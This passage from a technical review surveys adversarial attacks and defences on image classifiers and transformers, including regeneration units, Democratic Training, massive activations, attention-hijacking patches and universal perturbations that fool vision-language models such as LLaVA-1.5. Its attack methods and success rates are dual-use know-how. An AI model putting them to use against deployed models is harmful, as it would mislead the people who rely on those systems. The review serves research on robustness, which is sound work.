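A defender has no clean copy of the image to restore from, so Borkar and colleagues train "regeneration units", small stacks of four convolutional layers that take the vulnerable half of a layer's channels and output repaired versions. They add one unit to each of at most six layers and leave the original network's weights unchanged. They train the units on both clean and perturbed images, solely to make the network predict the correct label. To get enough variety, they randomly mix 25 real universal perturbations to produce 2,000 synthetic ones.

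The next table gives accuracy on the ImageNet validation set under universal perturbations with a limit of 10, computed on the undefended network.

| Network | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 56.4% | 10.9% | 54.2% |
| VGG-F | 58.4% | 15.0% | 55.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 68.6% | 26.0% | 65.3% |
| VGG-16 | 68.4% | 24.0% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 27.0% | 76.1% |

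Borkar and colleagues report clean accuracy only as part of a combined score for clean and attacked images. That score implies that the defence lowers clean accuracy by about two percentage points on VGG-16 and by less than one on the other networks.

The units also repaired damage from attacks they hadn't trained on, including those designed to make neurons fire. By the same calculation, accuracy rose from about 16% to 50% under Fast Feature Fool on CaffeNet, and from about 36% to 65% under GD-UAP on ResNet-152. Universal perturbations built in different ways therefore seem to cause similar damage in the early layers.

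Borkar and colleagues trained the units further on perturbations computed against the defence itself, then tested them against an adaptive attacker with full access to the units. The original universal-perturbation algorithm reached a fooling rate of 42% on the defended CaffeNet after 600 passes over its images, compared with about 90% on the undefended network. Under a stronger gradient-based universal attack, ResNet-152's accuracy was 73.1% with the defence, 27.0% without a defence and 72.7% with a published form of adversarial training against shared perturbations.

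Of the defences that act directly on activations, the regeneration defence of Borkar and colleagues has the best results under an adaptive attack. But it provides the least evidence about the role of firing strength, because a regeneration unit learns from adversarial examples and can raise, lower or rearrange activations in any way that restores the correct label. The similar result for ordinary adversarial training suggests that much of the benefit may come from the training examples. The defence was tested only against universal attacks, so an attacker who computes a new perturbation for each image might still succeed.

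### Democratic Training

Democratic Training, the defence that Sun and colleagues built on their entropy measurements, adds nothing to the network and changes its weights instead. They fine-tune the network to answer correctly even when a few features dominate a deep layer and its entropy is low. Each round has three steps:

1. Take a batch of clean images from a sample no larger than 5% of the training set.
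2. Change each image within a fixed limit so that the entropy of the last pooling or dense layer falls as far as possible.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce α · L(low-entropy images) + (1 − α) · L(clean images), where L is the classification loss and α sets the balance.

The second step uses no target label or universal perturbation. Fine-tuning took 7 to 36 minutes per network. It reduced the average entropy gap between clean and attacked images to 0.2% and lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points.

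The table gives averages over six or seven networks. The LaVAN attack adds a visible patch that covers 2% of the image. The untargeted attack counts as successful if it changes the label at all.

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted universal perturbation | 79.4% | 2.8% | 12.6% | 69.3% |
| LaVAN patch | 60.1% | 1.4% | 23.2% | 68.5% |
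| Untargeted universal perturbation | 90.7% | 30.0% | 9.2% | 62.6% |
| Targeted, recomputed on the fine-tuned network | – | 23.6% | – | 48.6% |

The last row shows the adaptive test, where the results are much less favourable than in the first row. The new perturbations produced the target label on 5.8% of images for GoogLeNet but on 40.9% for a ShuffleNet trained on Caltech101, a collection of object photographs. Fine-tuning makes effective universal perturbations harder to find but does not eliminate them. The 30% fooling rate for untargeted perturbations also covers a wide range, with VGG-19 still at 55.9%.

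Sun and colleagues compared their method with other defences on the targeted perturbations. One of these, DensePure, removes noise from several copies of the image and takes a majority vote on their predicted labels.

| Defence | Target label produced | Accuracy on attacked images | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Training | 2.8% | 69.3% | −2 points |
| Selective regeneration | 1.1% | 46.8% | −2.2 points |
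| Targeted adversarial training, same number of steps | 16.7% | 46.4% | −10.4 points |
| TRADES | 2.2% | 81.6% | −11.0 points |
| DensePure | 1.0% | 80.2% | −12.1 points |

Democratic Training keeps most of the clean accuracy, while TRADES and DensePure recover more of the attacked images. Democratic Training finds its low-entropy images by following a gradient in the pixels. These images are therefore adversarial examples, and the method is best understood as adversarial training aimed at a hidden layer. It did better than ordinary adversarial fine-tuning with the same number of steps, which suggests that the choice of examples helps. Sun and colleagues leave non-universal attacks to future work.

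The strongest evidence about the mechanism comes from another adaptive attack by Sun and colleagues, who computed targeted perturbations for ResNet50 with an extra term in the objective to control the entropy of the hidden layer. Clean images had an entropy of 7.1. The ordinary attack lowered it to 5.62 and succeeded on 76.4% of images. With a stronger entropy term, the attacked images had an entropy of 7.07, and the attack still succeeded on 75.9%. Success fell to 56.8% only when the entropy was pushed well above normal, to 7.43.

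A universal perturbation can therefore do nearly all its damage without making a few features dominate the layer, at least by this measure. Similarly, untargeted perturbations fooled VGG-19 on 94.3% of images before fine-tuning without clearly lowering entropy. The fine-tuned ResNet50 resisted the normal-entropy perturbations as well as the others, with success rates of 0.1% or less. These perturbations were apparently computed on the original network, because recomputing the ordinary attack on the fine-tuned one raised its success rate to 11.5%. Still, fine-tuning on low-entropy images protected the network from perturbations that don't lower entropy, so its benefit can't come only from correcting the imbalance that inspired it.

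## Very large activations in transformers

Bounded ReLUs and norm clipping both suppress unusually large activations. But transformers, the design behind today's language models and many image models, produce a few activations thousands of times larger than the rest even on ordinary inputs, and some models stop working without them.

### Hidden states and attention

A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or, in a vision transformer, square patches of an image. Each token has a hidden state h, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every layer adds something to it:

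hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

This running total is the residual stream. An entry that becomes large in one layer stays large until a later layer cancels it. Papers on transformers call each entry an activation, although it's a sum of many contributions and can be negative.

Each layer contains a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately, and an attention block, which moves information between tokens. Attention computes a query q, a key k and a value v from each token's hidden state. Token i then receives a weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ pᵢⱼvⱼ, with weights

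pᵢⱼ = e^(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ e^(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of a key. The weights add up to 1. If four tokens have equal scores, each gets a weight of 25%, but raising one score by 5 gives that token 98%.

### A few enormous, nearly constant values

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in its hidden state. In Meta's language model LLaMA2-7B, at most four of roughly 40,000 activations for a short sentence are massive. They always occupy the same two entries of the hidden state, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

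The table gives means and standard deviations over 100 texts.

| | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest activation | 2,556.8 ± 141.0 | −1,277.5 ± 14.6 |
| Second largest | −1,507.0 ± 83.0 | −787.8 ± 8.0 |
| Activation of median size | 0.2 ± 0.3 | −0.3 ± 0.6 |

A value of 2,600 in LLaMA2-7B's largest entry is normal by the z-score used earlier to measure over-activation (z = 0.3), while a value of 1.7 in the median-sized entry is five standard deviations above its mean.

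The largest activation still varies far more in absolute terms than the median one, so its variation might matter. To test this, Sun and colleagues changed the massive activations in the layer where they first appear and ran the rest of the model as usual. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and accuracy is averaged over five sets of test questions.

| | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
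|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm. The models therefore depend on the presence of the massive activations, but hardly on how they vary from text to text. Sun and colleagues conclude that the massive activations act like the constant b in a neuron's pre-activation. Similarly, in the vision transformer CLIP ViT-L, setting the two largest activations to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy significantly, but setting them to their means made almost no difference.

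A very large activation that stays nearly constant can give an attacker little influence over the model's answer. Suppose the correct answer's lead over its rival is 0.001M + 4s − 2.5, where M is a massive activation that stays near 2,500 and s is an ordinary activation that depends on the input. When M is 2,500, the first and last terms cancel, so the lead is 4s. If s is 0.3, an attacker can reverse the answer by lowering s to −0.1. To reverse it by changing M instead, the attacker would have to lower M by more than 1,200, almost half its value.

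The experiments that set massive activations to their means used ordinary text, though, and a value that is constant on ordinary text might not stay constant under attack. If an attacker could remove a massive activation, the results of setting them to zero suggest that the damage would be severe, but this would be a vulnerability to under-activation rather than over-activation.

### Where massive activations come from

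The immediate source of massive activations is now fairly clear. *House of Cards* (2024) traced them to the feed-forward block of an early layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrowed this down to a single channel in that block's input, whose position is fixed for each model. When the channel's value is high enough (or low enough, in some models), the block produces massive activations. An attacker might be able to exploit this channel.

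Researchers agree less about why training produces massive activations. Tokens with these activations usually become "attention sinks", which receive most of the other tokens' attention. In LLaMA2-7B, the sinks' contribution to the attention output is nearly the same for every token and every text, so Sun and colleagues argue that the model uses them to add a constant. They trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each attention head, which could supply the constant directly. It performed as well as the ordinary version and developed no massive activations.

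More recent work separates massive activations from attention sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, attribute the overlap between the two largely to a design choice, the normalisation of hidden states before each block. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that massive activations stabilise training by absorbing the gradients that concentrate on sinks. In its experiments, weakening the gradients that pass through the values mostly removed massive activations but left the sinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) instead traces massive activations to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. These explanations concern training and ordinary inputs, not attacks.

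### High-norm tokens in vision transformers

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found a related effect in image models. In the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, most tokens have a final norm between 0 and 100, but 2.37% have a norm above 150. These high-norm tokens start to stand out around layer 15 of 40. They appear only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They usually occur in patches that look like their neighbours, such as plain background.

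Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens to see what information they hold. A classifier given a high-norm token identified the patch's position 22.8% of the time, compared with 41.7% for a normal token. But high-norm tokens were better for classifying the whole image, with 69.0% accuracy against 65.8% for normal tokens on ImageNet, and 79.1% against 17.1% on a set of aircraft images. Darcet and colleagues infer that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. When they added "registers", extra learned tokens that belong to no patch, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

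Sun and colleagues suggest instead that registers act as constants. They replaced the registers in every layer of a trained DINOv2 with their average values, and the largest model's ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.0%. The two findings are compatible if a high-norm token has a few huge, nearly constant entries and hundreds of ordinary ones that describe the image. An attack on the image information would then change the ordinary entries, which contribute little to the norm.

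Very large activations could also make norms a poor target for an attacker. If a hidden state has one entry of 2,500 and 4,000 entries of 0.2, doubling all the small entries raises its norm by only 0.004%. This may be why the pseudo-semantic perturbation, which maximises activation norms, had so little effect on DeiT3. DeiT3 produces high-norm tokens, but the explanation applies only if the method measured hidden states that contain them.

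Removing massive tokens may not work as a defence either. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that masking these tokens in a vision transformer causes other suitable tokens to become massive in their place.

### Patches that draw attention to themselves

An attacker can also create a token that attracts attention the way a sink does. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, designed patches for this purpose. If the patch covers token t, their attack, Attention-Fool, raises the average score that the other tokens' queries give to its key,

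(1/n) Σⱼ qⱼ·kₜ/√d

where n is the number of tokens. It combines this across all layers, with more weight on the parts of the attention blocks where the score is highest, and adds the usual classification loss. A second version raises only the score from the class token, which collects the evidence for the final label.

Ordinary attacks tend to miss this weakness because the softmax is often saturated. In the transformers Lovisotto and colleagues examined, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. Their attack avoids the problem by targeting the scores before the softmax.

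They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with a 16 × 16 pixel patch, the size of one token, in the top left corner. The patch covers 0.5% of a standard image and 0.17% of an image 384 pixels wide. The table shows accuracy under projected gradient descent with momentum, using the class-token version of the attack.

| Network | Clean images | Classification loss only | With attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
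| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 80.6% | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

All the transformers were less accurate than ResNet50 under attack, even without the attention loss. One likely reason is that attention can carry information from a corner patch to every other token in a single layer, while a convolutional network spreads it more gradually. Lovisotto and colleagues note that a patch in the centre could do more damage to a convolutional network, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to the transformers. The attention loss made a large difference for ViT-B at 384 pixels but not for either DeiT-B model.

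The clearest evidence that misdirected attention can cause errors comes from DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image away from most objects and ignored detections that mostly overlapped the patch. In the ResNet101 version, an ordinary attack reduced mean average precision from 54.4 to 31.8. An attack that only directed the first transformer layer's attention to one token, with no term in its objective for the detector's output, reduced it to 2.1. This attention-only attack did more damage than the ordinary one in nine of the 12 combinations of model and patch size.

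High gain contributes to the weakness. The matrix that determines attention scores in DeiT-B's first layer has a largest singular value of 175, compared with 0.8 before training, so small changes to a token can greatly change its scores. But a key can also score highly without a massive activation, by pointing in the same direction as the queries. Visualisations by Lovisotto and colleagues show the patch's key moving into the cluster of queries. They measured attention and accuracy, not the size of the patch token's hidden state.

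### Universal perturbations aimed at values

In *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked which part of a vision-language model's image encoder, usually a vision transformer, an attacker should disturb. They used 200,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation limit of 16/255 to compute universal perturbations against the attention weights, queries, keys or values in different layers. Each perturbation maximised the cosine distance between the chosen part's outputs on clean and perturbed images.

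They then asked the models to name the main object in an image. An attack succeeded if the model's answer differed enough in meaning from its answer for the clean image.

| Part attacked | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, middle layers | 88.3% | 67.5% | 80.2% |
| Queries, middle layers | 35.8% | 92.3% | 92.1% |
| Keys, middle layers | 48.0% | 91.5% | 90.2% |
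| Values, middle layers | 93.6% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| Values, all layers | 21.8% | 40.5% | 88.9% |

Values in the middle layers were the best target for all three models, although queries and keys did almost as well on two of them. Values carry the content that attention passes on, so an attack on them directly changes what other tokens receive. Attacking all the layers at once was less effective, according to Kim and colleagues because the attack is diluted across parts that are hard to disturb. Dispersion reduction also worked best on the middle layers of VGG-16. Islam and colleagues found that attacked and clean patch tokens in a 12-layer vision transformer were very similar in the first three layers and diverged gradually in the middle ones, especially in the feed-forward blocks.

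In the main tests, the attack on values succeeded on 89.9% to 97.5% of images across five models, more often than attacks on the encoder's final output. The 89.9% figure is for MiniGPT-4 and overstates the attack's effect, because that model gave two sufficiently different answers to the same clean image 42.5% of the time. On a standard set of questions about images, the attack reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 0.3% for LLaVA-1.5 but only from 75.6% to 46.8% for InstructBLIP. Mild JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate from 96.1% to 49.3% on LLaVA-1.5 but only from 96.4% to 88.5% on Qwen2.5-VL.

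These rates aren't comparable with fooling rates for convolutional networks, which usually use a limit of 10 and count label changes. They also aren't evidence of over-activation, because cosine distance ignores vector length. *VIP* (2025) reduces the values of chosen tokens to weaken the information they carry, which is the opposite of over-activation.

### Do attacks work through massive activations?

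For CLIP encoders, Kim and colleagues' attack targets layers 14 to 17, just after the layer where Sun and colleagues found that massive activations first appear in CLIP ViT-L (layer 13). The two may be related, but Kim and colleagues chose the layers by how much disturbing them affected the language model, so their closeness to layer 13 could be a coincidence.

Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, suspect that adversarial attacks exploit massive activations. Their defence adds ten learned tokens to the input of a vision transformer, trained so that an attacked image produces nearly the same features as its clean version. They suspect that the tokens work by returning massive activations to their usual values. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for DINOv2, with attacks limited to 8/255.

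| Model size | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, with registers | Attacked, with robustness tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Base | 83.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Large | 85.5% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 62.9% |
| Giant | 85.2% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 63.1% |

The suspicion rests partly on the larger models' greater gains. But Sun and colleagues found no massive activations in the small DINOv2, and its accuracy under attack was still zero, so massive activations aren't necessary for vulnerability. Robustness tokens also helped the small model, which had no massive activations to restore. In the giant model, registers hold the massive activations that would otherwise appear in patch tokens, but they gave almost no protection. The accuracy with robustness tokens is also probably too high, because Pulfer and colleagues assumed that the tokens would stay secret and computed the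 attacks without them.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that massive activations make networks harder to attack. A ReLU neuron switches on or off where w · x + b = 0, and the distance from an input x to that boundary is

|w · x + b| / ‖w‖

A very large entry in x can make this distance large for every neuron in the layer, provided the neurons' weights on that entry aren't too small. A small perturbation then switches fewer neurons. Normalisation can also dampen small perturbations. If a token has 4,096 entries, two of them 2,600 and 1,500 and the rest 0.2, dividing by the root mean square shrinks the ordinary entries, and any small change to them, by a factor of about 47.

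To test the idea, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest activations in three models to zero and measured how many predictions stayed the same under attack. For comparison, they set an equal number of randomly chosen activations to zero.

| Model | Measure | Intact | Largest set to zero | Random ones set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | Clean accuracy | 71.9% | 59.4% | 71.7% |
| ViT Tiny | Unchanged under attack | 39.8% | 21.9% | 38.8% |
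| Small GPT | Clean accuracy | 63.5% | 26.0% | 63.7% |
| Small GPT | Unchanged under attack | 59.4% | 2.0% | 57.3% |
| Pythia 160M | Clean accuracy | 41.2% | 21.1% | 40.6% |
| Pythia 160M | Unchanged under attack | 6.6% | 1.0% | 6.1% |

This is evidence that large activations don't always make a network more vulnerable, but it's weaker evidence that they protect the network. Removing them also damages the model on clean inputs, and a damaged model may change its answers more easily for other reasons. A fairer comparison would use a model whose clean accuracy had been lowered by the same amount without changing the massive activations.

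No published experiment appears to show that an attack causes errors by changing massive activations. Sun and colleagues' method could test this by running an attacked image through CLIP ViT-L, setting only the massive activations to their averages on clean images, and checking whether the model then predicts the correct label.
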